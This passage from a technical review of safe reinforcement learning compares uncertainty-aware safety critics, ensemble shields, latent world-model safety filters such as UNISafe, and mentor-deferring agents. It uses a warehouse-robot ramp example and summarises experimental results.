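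In a driving simulator, CARL was trained on cars between 0.05 and 0.1 units wide and then tested on turning a corner with wider ones. At a width of 0.2, it was the only method that made the turn. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same networks with and without the penalty, the car with the penalty drove more slowly and took the corner wider. In a task where a robot hand rotates two balls, CARL also dropped fewer balls than ordinary planning at all six ball sizes. On a cart with a much longer pole than in training, though, it only delayed the fall, and nearly every attempt still ended in a catastrophe. On familiar cars and poles, it got slightly less reward than the other methods.

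A second version of CARL scored each plan by the worse half of its predicted rewards, without estimating the risk of catastrophe separately. On a simulated running robot with a disabled joint, this version received a reward of about 750, compared with about 1,400 for the version with the catastrophe penalty and nearly 1,200 for ordinary planning. The result supports Geibel and Wysotzki's case for estimating risk separately from reward.

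### The Uncertain Safety Critic

The conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues raises the estimated risk of untried actions regardless of how uncertain its estimate is for each state. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this flattens the risk estimates. A policy learns to avoid danger by following the slope of the estimated cost, so it gets no direction when the estimate is high everywhere. The paper's Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) is meant to be conservative mainly where its estimates are uncertain.

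USC uses one network and measures its uncertainty about a recorded step from the network's gradient, a list of how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly:

u = g (Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + δI)⁻¹ gᵀ

The vector g is the gradient for the step being scored. The sum runs over all the steps in the current training batch, and δ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. If many steps in the batch depend on the same weights as this one, u is small. Suppose a critic has one weight for crowding and one for slope. In a batch of 100 steps, 99 are on level floor and depend only on the crowding weight, and one is on a slight slope and depends only on the slope weight. With gradients of length 1 and a δ of 0.01, u is about 0.01 for each level step and 0.99 for the sloping one.

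USC then multiplies a penalty in the training loss by log(1 + u), and doubles this weight if the estimated cost is above the batch average. In the example, the sloping step gets nearly 70 times the weight of a level one before any doubling. The penalty is

log Σ exp z(s, a′) − z(s, a)

where z is the critic's output on a standardised scale, a is the recorded action and the a′ are random alternatives. Bethell and colleagues describe it as a way to overestimate the cost of the alternatives. Minimising the formula as printed does the opposite, lowering the estimates for the alternatives and raising the one for the recorded action. Bethell and colleagues print the same formula in the short conference version, so either the sign is a slip in both or the penalty works differently from its description.

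A further procedure, called refinement, moves the estimates for the most uncertain steps in each batch towards the recorded costs of their nearest neighbours. It gives closer neighbours more weight and limits how far an estimate can move at once. If the neighbours of the sloping step are all on level floor and had a cost of 0, its new target is 0, so the estimate becomes more definite without any new evidence about slopes. Average cost during training was still lower with refinement than without it on all six tasks.

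During training, USC had the highest reward on four of the six tasks, though on one of them it tied with a version of USC without refinement. On a task where a simulated car must press the right button, USC's average cost was 6.0, compared with 9.5 for a system without a critic. This is the paper's headline reduction of about 40 per cent, but a cost of 6.0 is still over the budget of 5. On another task, the slopes of USC's cost map had an error of 0.10, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic and 1.95 for a conservative one.

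Costs after training were much higher on the harder tasks. These are averages over ten runs, with a budget of 5 in each task and the share of runs that completed the task in brackets:

| Task | Ordinary safety critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among 20 hazards | 31.2 (100%) | 27.0 (100%) | 20.2 (100%) |
| Press a button, easier layout | 0.0 (50%) | 7.9 (70%) | 15.9 (100%) |
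| Press a button, harder layout | 0.0 (0%) | 14.1 (80%) | 13.6 (100%) |

USC completed every run, but its costs were two to four times the budget. Costs also varied so much between runs that ten runs are too few to rank the methods with confidence. Bethell and colleagues do show that USC's prediction errors rise with its uncertainty score, which is necessary for a margin based on that score to work.

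USC has the same gap as the conservative critic before it. It computes u only for recorded steps, so the warehouse ramp, which the robot has never driven, doesn't get a score. When the robot acts, the filter compares the critic's single estimate with a threshold and adds no margin.

### The maximum of four critics

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, apply the maximum rule when the system acts. Their agent doesn't change its weights after training. It adapts by taking the record of its earlier episodes as an input. A shield with four cost critics checks its proposed actions against B, the cost it may still incur in the current episode:

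b = B − max(Q₁, Q₂, Q₃, Q₄)

If b is negative, the shield multiplies the action's weight in the random choice between actions by e^b. Suppose the remaining budget is 1 and the critics predict costs of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 2.0. The mean, 0.93, is within the budget, but the maximum exceeds it by 1, so b is −1. The action keeps only 37 per cent of its weight, though the agent may still choose it. In the experiments, the shield also multiplied the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5 before the comparison, which partly offsets the caution added by using the maximum.

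Three of the five test tasks involve unfamiliar places. During training, most goals and obstacles were near the centre of the map, and in the tests they were near the edges, where the agent couldn't see them and had to find them by trial. The other two tasks asked simulated robots to run at new speeds within the trained range. Kwon and colleagues compared the shielded agent with SCARED, the policy it is built on, without a shield:

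| Task | Cost without shield | Cost with shield | Reward without shield | Reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world with hidden obstacles | 1.66 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Four-legged runner | 1.34 | 0.34 | 248 | 324 |
| Two-legged runner | 1.84 | 0.35 | 253 | 154 |

In the other two navigation tasks, the shielded agent had higher costs in the first episodes and lower costs from the second or third onwards. So the shield protected the agent less when the place was new to it, before it had learned over a few episodes where the obstacles were.

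The lower costs may not be due to the maximum. Kwon and colleagues checked how often a critic's estimate was at least as high as the cost of the next step plus the discounted estimate for what followed. The maximum of the four critics passed this check more often than their mean on three tasks and less often on two. The largest gain was from 79 to 90 per cent. Taking the maximum raises the estimate for the following step as well as the current one, so it need not make the two more consistent. Osband and colleagues recommend training each critic on its own predictions, but here each target uses the higher estimate from two critics drawn at random, which may reduce the disagreement that the maximum depends on.

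### When all the networks are wrong together

Both rules fail if the networks agree on a wrong answer. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* warns that when the networks' predictions are highly correlated, the estimated uncertainty is low even if their shared prediction is inaccurate. Such agreement is likely when the networks share a design and training records, because the same factors then determine every network's default.

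Suppose five networks train on the earlier set of 10,000 states with 100 failures, and each predicts the failure rate in its own data for the ramp. Bootstrapping gives each network a slightly different number of failures, typically within 10 of 100, so their predictions have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.001. With a β of 2, the risk is 0.012 and the filter lets the robot drive. Blocking the ramp would take a β of 40. If the records contain no failures, every bootstrap sample also contains none, and all five networks may predict 0 everywhere. Osband and colleagues describe the same problem with rewards, where an ensemble trained on data without any rewards may learn to predict zero in every state.

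Networks that continue a trend can also fail together. Rocha and colleagues tested ensembles on a wave pattern whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. A model that has found the exact rule can determine the right answer from the training data for 56.3 per cent of the queries far from that data. The ensembles answered these queries wrongly and with high confidence.

Random priors are the usual fix, because they give each member its own default. Suppose the trainable part of every member reverts to a constant on the ramp, but the frozen parts still differ and spread the predictions around 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a β of 2, the risk is then 0.21, and the filter blocks the ramp even though the records contain no evidence of danger there. *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Operator Networks using Randomized Priors* (2022) cites a theoretical result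 that uncertainty from random priors errs on the high side and reliably detects OOD inputs.

But the designer still sets the size of that margin by choosing a scale for the priors, much as they would choose a default value. If the frozen networks spread the predictions by only 0.01, the same rule gives 0.03 and the robot drives. Unlike a default value, the margin shrinks by itself once the robot collects data. The frozen networks must also respond differently to the ramp and the aisle. If the two look alike on camera, each frozen network may give them nearly the same output, and the trainable part then cancels it in both places.

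Random networks may also happen to resemble one another, so *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2023) makes the priors differ as much as possible. On classic control and exploration tasks, agents with these priors needed considerably less experience than agents with purely random ones. Both this paper and Osband and colleagues' work use uncertainty to encourage exploration, and neither tests whether a margin based on that uncertainty is large enough to prevent accidents.

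### World models that drift back to familiar ground

Disagreement can also disappear while a system plans ahead. Many robots with cameras use a latent world model, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how that list will change. A rollout is a sequence of such predictions, each made from the one before without new images. Safety filters such as UNISafe use disagreement between latent predictions as a warning.

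Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether the warning lasts through a rollout. They used the world model from Dreamer, a system that learns a task largely by practising in its own predictions. They trained it five times on each of four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and moving a cheetah, a hopper and a walker. Five extra networks predicted the next latent state, and their disagreement measured the uncertainty. From each training run, they took the ten starting states with the most disagreement and the ten with the least, and ran 50-step rollouts from them.

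To find the true error, they trained another network to read the positions of the body from the latent state, then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the positions. Disagreement stayed low for predictions from familiar starting states, although the error grew. When predictions started from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the same low level, while the error kept growing. When the model received a new image at every step, its predictions from familiar states stayed accurate, and its initially large errors from unfamiliar states shrank.

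Berger and colleagues explain the fall in disagreement by an attractor, a region of latent states towards which the model's predictions drift. The model has learned mostly from ordinary movement, so a rollout that starts in an odd position soon predicts ordinary movement, where the five networks have plenty of data and agree. For comparison, the researchers looked at a model that works directly with joint positions and speeds instead of images. From an unfamiliar state, its rollout became unstable, and its uncertainty rose along with its error.

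The drift also made the model too optimistic. In rollouts without new images, it consistently predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. The data in the familiar region came largely from a policy that had learned to do the task well, so a model that drifts towards that region predicts success. Berger and colleagues measured only reward, but a risk estimator that reads the same latent states could underestimate risk in the same way.

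Suppose the warehouse robot simulates driving up the ramp. At the first step, the networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.08. By the second step, the model already predicts something closer to a level aisle, and the standard deviation falls to 0.03, then to 0.01 and then to almost nothing. Over 50 steps, the disagreement adds up to about 0.12. If it had stayed at 0.08 throughout, the sum would be 4. A planner that adds up the disagreement along the route, as SOOPER does, would give the ramp about a thirtieth of the penalty it should.

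The evidence for the error and the lost warning is stronger than the evidence for the attractor. Measurements of the error and the warning cover all four tasks and two versions of the world model, and each average comes from 500 rollouts. The attractor appears in two-dimensional plots of the latent states, an analysis that Berger and colleagues call qualitative. They also used the ensemble's disagreement to pick the unfamiliar starting states. This excluded states where all five networks agreed on a wrong prediction from the start, so the experiment may understate how often the warning fails.

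Berger and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these models compress images, and that a better measure of uncertainty alone would not fix the problem. Disagreement was high at the start of the unfamiliar rollouts, so a filter is more likely to catch the ramp if it acts on the first few predicted steps than if it averages over all 50.

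## Detecting unfamiliar states and marking them as failures

A filter that adds a margin for ignorance to the predicted risk can still allow an unfamiliar action if the predicted risk is low enough. If five networks give the ramp a mean risk of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.015, the total with a β of 2 is 0.04, which is under the threshold, so the robot drives. A designer can instead set a separate threshold for unfamiliarity and treat every state beyond it as a failure, whatever its predicted risk. The filter then treats the ramp the same as a fall until the robot has data on it.

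### What the detectors measure

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how much an input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some detectors use a density model, which estimates how common similar inputs were in the training data. The score is then usually −log P(s, a), where P is the estimated density of state s and action a, so rare inputs score high. The score is 4.6 if one recorded step in 100 resembles the current one, and 11.5 if one in 100,000 does.

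Reconstruction detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The network learns only from training images, so a badly rebuilt image suggests an unfamiliar scene. Ensemble-disagreement detectors typically compare several networks' predictions of the next state.

A classifier can also detect unfamiliar states. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses one to estimate whether a state lies within a set of demonstrations, and the critic caps the estimated reward of states outside it. This reduced safety violations on four simulated tasks compared with methods that try to infer the constraints, but it earned less reward on tasks with a lot of interaction.

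All these scores measure unfamiliarity, which is only loosely related to danger. If the records contain 300 falls, a fall will score as familiar even though it is dangerous. Engineers also have no correct answers to check a detector against, because reinforcement learning has no labels or ground truth, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out.

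### An alarm without an action

The detector's score doesn't rank the possible responses to an alarm. Suppose the alarm goes off when the loaded robot is already two metres up the ramp. Stopping may be safe, or braking on the slope may tip the load. Reversing takes the robot back over ground it has crossed only once.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three possible responses: deferring, halting or switching to a fallback controller. It warns that none of this guarantees safety. A missed alarm lets a dangerous operation continue, and false alarms cause needless shutdowns or teach operators to ignore them. An alarm must also come while the robot still has a safe way out, so the system must look more than one step ahead.

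### Staying on familiar ground

A robot that checks only whether its next step is familiar can drive into a trap. Suppose it has often entered a narrow side passage where it can't stop or turn, and engineers have always lifted it out before the ramp at the far end. Entering the passage makes up 2 per cent of the recorded steps, driving along it 1 per cent, and the ramp 0.001 per cent. A density filter with a threshold of 0.5 per cent lets the robot enter the passage and drive along it, but at the far end the only action left is to take the ramp, which the filter rejects.

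Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, addressed this problem a year before Kang's study of networks that revert to a constant. Their model scores an action by the least familiar step on the most familiar route that follows it:

G(s, a) = max{ −log P(s, a), min G(s′, a′) }

The minimum is over the next actions a′. Entering the passage has a score of 11.5 because every route from there leads over the ramp. The filter blocks the entry because this score exceeds 5.3, which corresponds to the threshold of 0.5 per cent.

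Planning more steps ahead with an ordinary density model doesn't solve the problem. For any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a case where the dead end lies just beyond it, so even a planner that knows the dynamics and the data distribution perfectly would miss it. G doesn't have this limit because its updates carry low density back to earlier states over any number of steps, much as a safety critic's updates carry back the risk of a fall.

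The function G is itself a neural network, so it can overestimate the familiarity of actions missing from the records. To prevent this, the researchers added the penalty from conservative Q-learning.

They tested the model as a constraint on a planner in three simulations: a one-legged hopper, a lunar lander and a patient whose glucose level the planner had to control. With the best threshold for each method, the model outperformed a density constraint, an ensemble constraint and no constraint in all three. The threshold mattered a great deal. The hopper fell over with a loose one, reached its goal with a medium one and stood still with a strict one.

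This constraint is meant to keep a planner where its predictions are reliable, but a planner can reliably predict a fall it has seen many times, so familiar states aren't necessarily safe. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) ties familiarity to safety by training only on safe demonstrations, which must also exclude states that look safe but from which a crash is already unavoidable.

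Their barrier function is trained to be positive in demonstrated states and negative elsewhere. The demonstrations contain no examples of other states, so the researchers generate them. They train a second network to imitate the demonstrator, draw random actions, and keep those to which this network assigns a low probability. A learned dynamics model predicts the state one step after each of these actions, and the barrier function is trained to be negative there. Training also discourages the function's value from falling too quickly along the demonstrated routes. At run time, the filter replaces a proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies this limit on how quickly the value falls.

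In a simulated room with an obstacle, a controller that headed straight for its goal spent 46.7 per cent of the time in collision or out of bounds, and the filter cut this to 0.28 per cent. In a corridor with four corners, the filter cut time in collision from 81 to 1.56 per cent for a car whose controller only drove straight ahead. The strictest density filter cut these figures to 2.48 and 8.78 per cent, but it changed the controller's actions far more. An ensemble filter barely helped on either task. When none of 200 sampled actions passed their thresholds, the density and ensemble filters let the original action through, so they didn't protect the robot where every option was unfamiliar.

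Castañeda and colleagues don't guarantee that the robot stays in familiar states, because training enforces the conditions only at individual data points. Their method also can't distinguish a dangerous action from a harmless one that the demonstrator never took.

### UNISafe: the car that jumps out of a hazard

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces UNISafe, which combines recorded failures, where they exist, with a penalty for unfamiliarity. UNISafe builds on Dreamer, the type of world model that Berger and colleagues later tested. The model learns from a fixed set of camera recordings, with labels for visible failures. A classifier takes the latent state z and returns a known margin ℓ(z), which is positive for a safe state and negative for a failure.

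In one example, a simulated car has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the training recordings never show it entering the rectangle. When the world model predicts what happens if the car drives in, the imagined car suddenly reappears in a safe place outside. A filter trained on such predictions learns that driving into the rectangle ends safely.

After the jump, the predicted state looks perfectly normal, so a detector that examines only predicted states will miss the error. UNISafe therefore scores the combination of the current latent state and the action. Several small networks (ten for the car, five for the robot arm) each predict the next latent state as a mean and a spread, and the score is

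u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

H is a form of entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Subtracting the second term removes the randomness that the individual networks predict and leaves their disagreement. Suppose two networks predict positions 4 centimetres apart. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the two hardly overlap and u is 0.67, but with standard deviations of 4 centimetres u is only 0.12.

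UNISafe then combines the two warnings into one safety margin:

m = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

Here ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive constant that sets the scale of the penalty. These are some invented values for the warehouse, with an ε of 0.5 and a κ of 1:

| Situation | Known margin ℓ | Disagreement u | κ(ε − u) | Combined margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar aisle | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
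| Robot tipping over, as in the records | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Ramp, which the model predicts to be safe | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

Because the formula takes the minimum, an optimistic prediction for the ramp can't offset the disagreement, as it could in a sum.

The next step is to find the states from which the robot can still avoid a negative margin. Leaving out a discount used in training, the safety value is

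V(z) = min{ m, max V(z′) }

where the maximum runs over the actions available to the robot. This is the Lyapunov density model's formula turned upside down: V is the worst margin on the best available route. At the foot of the ramp, the robot can turn round, which keeps V at 0.4. If it arrives too fast to stop, every action leads onto the ramp and V is already −0.7.

Reinforcement learning inside the world model produces V and a backup policy that chooses the action with the highest V. The imagined runs last up to 20 steps for the car and 30 for the arm. At run time, the filter allows a proposed action if its disagreement is at most ε and the value of the next state is above a small positive limit. Otherwise the backup policy, which was trained to return to familiar, safe states, takes over.

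The backup policy can also encounter unfamiliar states, for example if the camera image has changed. Seo and colleagues therefore make the robot halt and request human help if even the backup action has a disagreement above ε. On a real arm, the filter kept working when the target block had a new colour and halted the arm when the scene looked very different from the training images.

### Setting the threshold with familiar data

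The value of ε determines which steps count as failures, and the researchers have no examples of unknown hazards to tune it on. They use conformal prediction, which needs only familiar data. First they set aside some recorded runs that no network has trained on. For each run, they find the score that 95 per cent of its steps stay below. They sort these scores from lowest to highest and set ε to the one in position

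k = (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up

where N is the number of runs and α is the acceptable share of runs with too many alarms. For one of the robot-arm tasks, N was 100 and α was 0.05, so ε was the 96th score.

A new run from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions in the enlarged ranking, so the probability that it falls at or below ε is at least 96/101, just over 95 per cent. When it does, at least 95 per cent of its steps pass without an alarm. The researchers also considered requiring every step to pass, but that produced thresholds too loose to catch many OOD steps.

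The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one. A detector that returned random numbers would meet it while flagging at most about one step in 20 on the ramp. Conformal prediction limits false alarms on familiar data, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch any particular share of unfamiliar hazards.

Seo and colleagues also argue that a step that scores above ε can be reliably classified as OOD, because such scores are rare in familiar data. Whether the classification is reliable also depends on how rare unfamiliar steps are. Suppose the robot takes 10,000 steps a day and ten are unfamiliar. If 5 per cent of the familiar steps score above ε, there are about 500 false alarms and at most ten correct ones.

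The guarantee also requires new runs to come from the same source as the calibration runs, but a filter that changes the robot's behaviour also changes which states it visits. *When World Models Lie* recalibrates during operation. Its filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation, uses the difference to adjust a set of plausible errors, and takes the lowest safety value those errors allow.

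### Results on the simulated car

In the first test, the car had to stay out of two strips along the edges of its area. The training data consisted of 1,000 safe runs that never entered them. The researchers knew the true dynamics, so they could calculate exactly which states were safe and compare several novelty scores. "Safe" was the positive class, so a true positive is a safe state that the filter accepts. The last column gives the share of runs from safe starting states in which the backup policy avoided failure.

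| Novelty score | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states refused | Runs without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNISafe, calibrated ε | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| UNISafe, ε raised by 0.3 | 98% | 43% | not reported |
| UNISafe, ε lowered by 0.3 | 85% | 96% | not reported |
| Variance of the ensemble's mean predictions | 88% | 97% | 94% |
| Largest predicted spread | 78% | 88% | 79% |
| Density of state and action | 98% | 87% | 77% |
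| Density of state alone | 99% | 56% | 64% |

Raising ε by 0.3 let through more than half of the unsafe states. The calibrated value worked well, but confirming this required the known answers, because the calibration runs contained no hazards. The weak result for density of the state alone fits the jumping car example, where the world model turns an unfamiliar step into a familiar-looking state.

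This test suits the method because the unfamiliar strips were also the dangerous ones. In a second test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle in the middle, and the area outside the map was unfamiliar but safe. The researchers used the car's true position from the simulator to switch off the novelty penalty outside the map, which prevented needless caution there. A warehouse robot would have no such information for switching off the penalty in a harmless new aisle.

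The second test used training data from 1,000 expert runs that avoided danger and 50 random runs, some of which failed. A filter that used only the known margin accepted 30 per cent of the unsafe states, while UNISafe accepted 5 per cent. The backup policy started from 181 difficult positions with the car pointed at the obstacle, and it avoided failure in 82 per cent of runs with the novelty penalty and 63 per cent without it. The advantage disappeared with more data on danger. When the training set included 500 or 1,000 random runs, both filters classified states with a balanced accuracy of 0.97.

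### Results with blocks

The next task was a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. A run was incomplete if time ran out before a success or a failure. These are the results for 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Incomplete | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
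| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Conservative loss, recorded data (CQL) | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| Conservative loss, with imagined data (COMBO) | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| UNISafe with ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

With UNISafe, 21 fewer runs per 100 failed, 14 more succeeded and 7 more ran out of time than with no filter. The version with ensemble variance had slightly fewer failures, but more than a quarter of its runs were incomplete. Ensemble variance also penalises steps that are merely unpredictable.

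The two conservative filters, CQL and COMBO, have no novelty score and rely on the penalty from conservative Q-learning (CQL). CQL reduced failures to 33 per cent, while COMBO left them at 41 per cent and replaced more than half of the actions. Seo and colleagues explain that the penalty distorts the values, so zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe states. They had to use calibration data to choose a new cut-off, and the filters still did worse than one that ignored novelty.

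UNISafe's advantage was larger when a different policy, trained to imitate 200 safe runs, controlled the arm. Without a filter, this policy failed in 44 per cent of runs. The filter for known failures raised this to 51 per cent. UNISafe reduced it to 15 per cent, but incomplete runs rose from 4 to 28 per cent. In a harder version of the task, with blocks of different size, weight and friction, UNISafe cut the original policy's failures from 52 to 22 per cent.

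The researchers also tried using the same disagreement score, u, as a penalty instead of a threshold. They trained a policy from recorded data and subtracted half of u from its reward at each step. The policy still failed in 63 per cent of runs, and in 95 per cent on the harder version. Adding UNISafe as a filter reduced these rates to 26 and 36 per cent. This suggests that a separate threshold works better than a penalty the policy can trade against reward, at least at the one penalty weight reported.

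In a hardware test, a robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top without knocking the tower over. The training set had 720 runs, of which 90 were failures. The researchers took 50 recorded action sequences that had ended in a collapse and replayed them with a filter in place. The tower collapsed in 8 per cent of the runs with UNISafe and in 82 per cent with the filter for known failures, even though the researchers had given that filter a stricter limit to make the comparison fair. Every sequence in the test was dangerous, so the result doesn't show how often UNISafe would interrupt safe ones. The arrangement of the blocks also stayed the same, apart from small shifts in position.

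Safety filters block some safe actions because of how the world model compresses images. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines cases where a safe and an unsafe state share one latent state, so a filter calibrated to reject the unsafe state must also reject the safe one. Of three designs, the one with a separate encoder trained for safety had the least overlap between safe and unsafe states, blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

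UNISafe's conformal guarantee covers only the detector. The filter as a whole has not been proven safe, and it assumes the robot starts in a familiar, safe state. Predictions can also be wrong for familiar steps. Later tests showed both missed dangers and stalled robots.

### Letting the familiar region grow

UNISafe learns from fixed recordings, so it treats the ramp as off limits until engineers collect more data and retrain it. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, which repeatedly collects data and retrains by itself.

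The method starts with some initial data and a definition of failure. An ensemble of seven networks learns to predict the next state. All state-action pairs whose epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold form the certain set. A safety filter then trains entirely inside this model. It receives a reward of 1 for every step that is both safe and in the certain set. Whether the robot fails or leaves the certain set, the imagined run ends and the filter receives the same penalty of −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 at the discount of 0.99 used here.

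The filter's value Q gives a lower bound on the expected number of steps before the robot fails or leaves the certain set:

expected steps ≥ log_γ( (1 − Q(1 − γ))/2 )

If the learned value is accurate, a Q of 0 corresponds to at least 69 steps and a Q of 90 to at least 298. Training also penalises the filter for ruling out more actions than necessary, since otherwise it could score well by blocking almost every action.

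A second policy then learns the task with the filter in place, partly in the model and partly through 40,000 steps in the real environment. The new data make the model more certain near the edge of the familiar region, so the next filter can allow more. If this worked as intended in the warehouse, the robot would first learn the floor around the ramp, then the lowest part of the slope, and gradually the rest.

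Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In the first, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track. Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per training run and earned the highest reward of the safe methods. In the second, a two-legged walker had to move forward without falling or jumping too high, and Dyna-SAuR earned about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian, an established safe method. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of the three comparison methods, although a method without safety measures earned more reward.

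These counts leave out the initial data, which the researchers collected without safety constraints. The cart needed 30,000 initial steps. The walker needed 4 million because the model has to be accurate for many combinations of movements across the walker's six joints. In a real warehouse, someone would have to collect such data safely before the method could start.

The researchers also checked whether the model's predictions were accurate inside the certain set. For the first five models in one training run on the cart, they compared predictions with the simulator on two cross-sections of the state space. Every tested pair in the certain set had a one-step error below 0.01. The accurate region was considerably larger than the certain set, so the filter also kept the cart out of places that the model already predicted well.

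On the cart, the certain set expanded far beyond the initial data and eventually reached the goal. On the walker, which has 17 state variables instead of four, it expanded less and the reward stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest having the robot seek out data that would improve the model.

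## Asking for help instead of assigning a value

UNISafe and Dyna-SAuR still give the ramp a value, that of a failure. On the fourth view, a robot without data on the ramp has no basis for any value and should leave the decision to someone who knows more. An engineer who has taken loaded robots up similar ramps knows things the robot can't compute from trips along level aisles. Kang and colleagues trained a network to abstain on unfamiliar images, but a robot that abstains still has to do something next, so it needs a mentor (a person or a policy known to be safe) and a rule for when to ask.

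### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that holds many world models at once. Each model predicts what follows an action, given everything that has happened so far. The agent weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every step.

To plan, the agent keeps the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a share β of its belief. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those models. Here are four invented models for the warehouse, with a β of 0.95:

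| World model | Weight | Running total | Kept | Value of ramp | Value of aisle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp is sound | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Ramp is sound but slow | 0.30 | 0.90 | yes | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Ramp often tips the load | 0.08 | 0.98 | yes | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ramp collapses | 0.02 | 1.00 | no | 0 | 0.4 |

The ramp's value is about 0.70 on average, but its lowest value among the three kept models is 0.1, so the agent takes the aisle. With a β of 0.85, it would keep only two models and drive up the ramp. Engineers can set β to avoid the extreme pessimism that Gaskett found did more harm than good, but the agent then ignores the fourth model. If only that model predicted harm, β would have to be at least 0.98 to keep the robot off the ramp.

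The agent uses a separate test to decide whether to ask for help. It draws one world model at random according to the weights, and one model of the mentor's behaviour from a second weighted set. It defers to the mentor if the mentor, as modelled, would earn more in that world than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive number. If the agent thinks the mentor is equally likely to take the ramp or the aisle, and the random number is spread evenly between 0 and 2, it defers on about 8 per cent of its visits to the foot of the ramp. It also defers whenever every plan has a worst case of zero, because it then has no reason to prefer any of them.

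Cohen and Hutter's main theorem is about unprecedented events, such as the first time a robot breaks a sprinkler pipe. The probability that the agent never causes a given event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

Here w is the initial weight of a particular model, a copy of the true world in which the reward drops to zero for ever once the event happens. Until then, the two are identical, so no observation can distinguish them. As long as the agent keeps the copy under consideration, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero, and the agent either picks another plan or asks. If w is 0.02, a β of 0.999 gives a guarantee of 95 per cent, while a β of 0.95 gives a negative number and therefore no guarantee.

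The engineers don't have to list the catastrophes in advance, or even be able to describe them. But a sufficiently pessimistic robot also defers to the mentor in new situations that are harmless, such as the first trip up a safe ramp.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. If the mentor tosses a coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, the agent eventually outperforms the mentor by choosing the better action more than half the time. These results hold in the limit, so an engineer can't use them to estimate how many years the agent will keep asking for help.

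They also rest on strong assumptions. The agent's models must include the true world and the mentor's real policy, and real rewards must never fall below some positive minimum. The theorem covers only events that programs of a chosen complexity can recognise, and it does not rule out the mentor causing the catastrophe. A set of models rich enough to include the true world is also far too large to compute with. Cohen and Hutter accept this and present the agent as a design for others to approximate.

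### Mistakes that cannot be made good

A robot can make up for a wasted trip by doing better on later ones. Most learning theory treats every mistake this way: it adds up the rewards and asks only that the average loss per step shrink to zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the sum with a product. Each round's payoff μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, and the learner tries to maximise

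μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

A learner's average loss can be low even when it has little chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe. Suppose a learner makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 rounds, each with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Its average loss is 0.0005 per round. If it has made 1,000 such mistakes after a million rounds, the average falls to 0.00005, so by the usual standard it is learning well. But its chance of surviving even the first 10,000 rounds is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

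The learner never observes the chance of catastrophe, because a trip that ends well doesn't reveal how likely it was to end badly. It learns only by asking the mentor, who demonstrates an action for the current situation. To draw conclusions about other situations, it relies on an assumption called local generalisation. Under this assumption, if the learner copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

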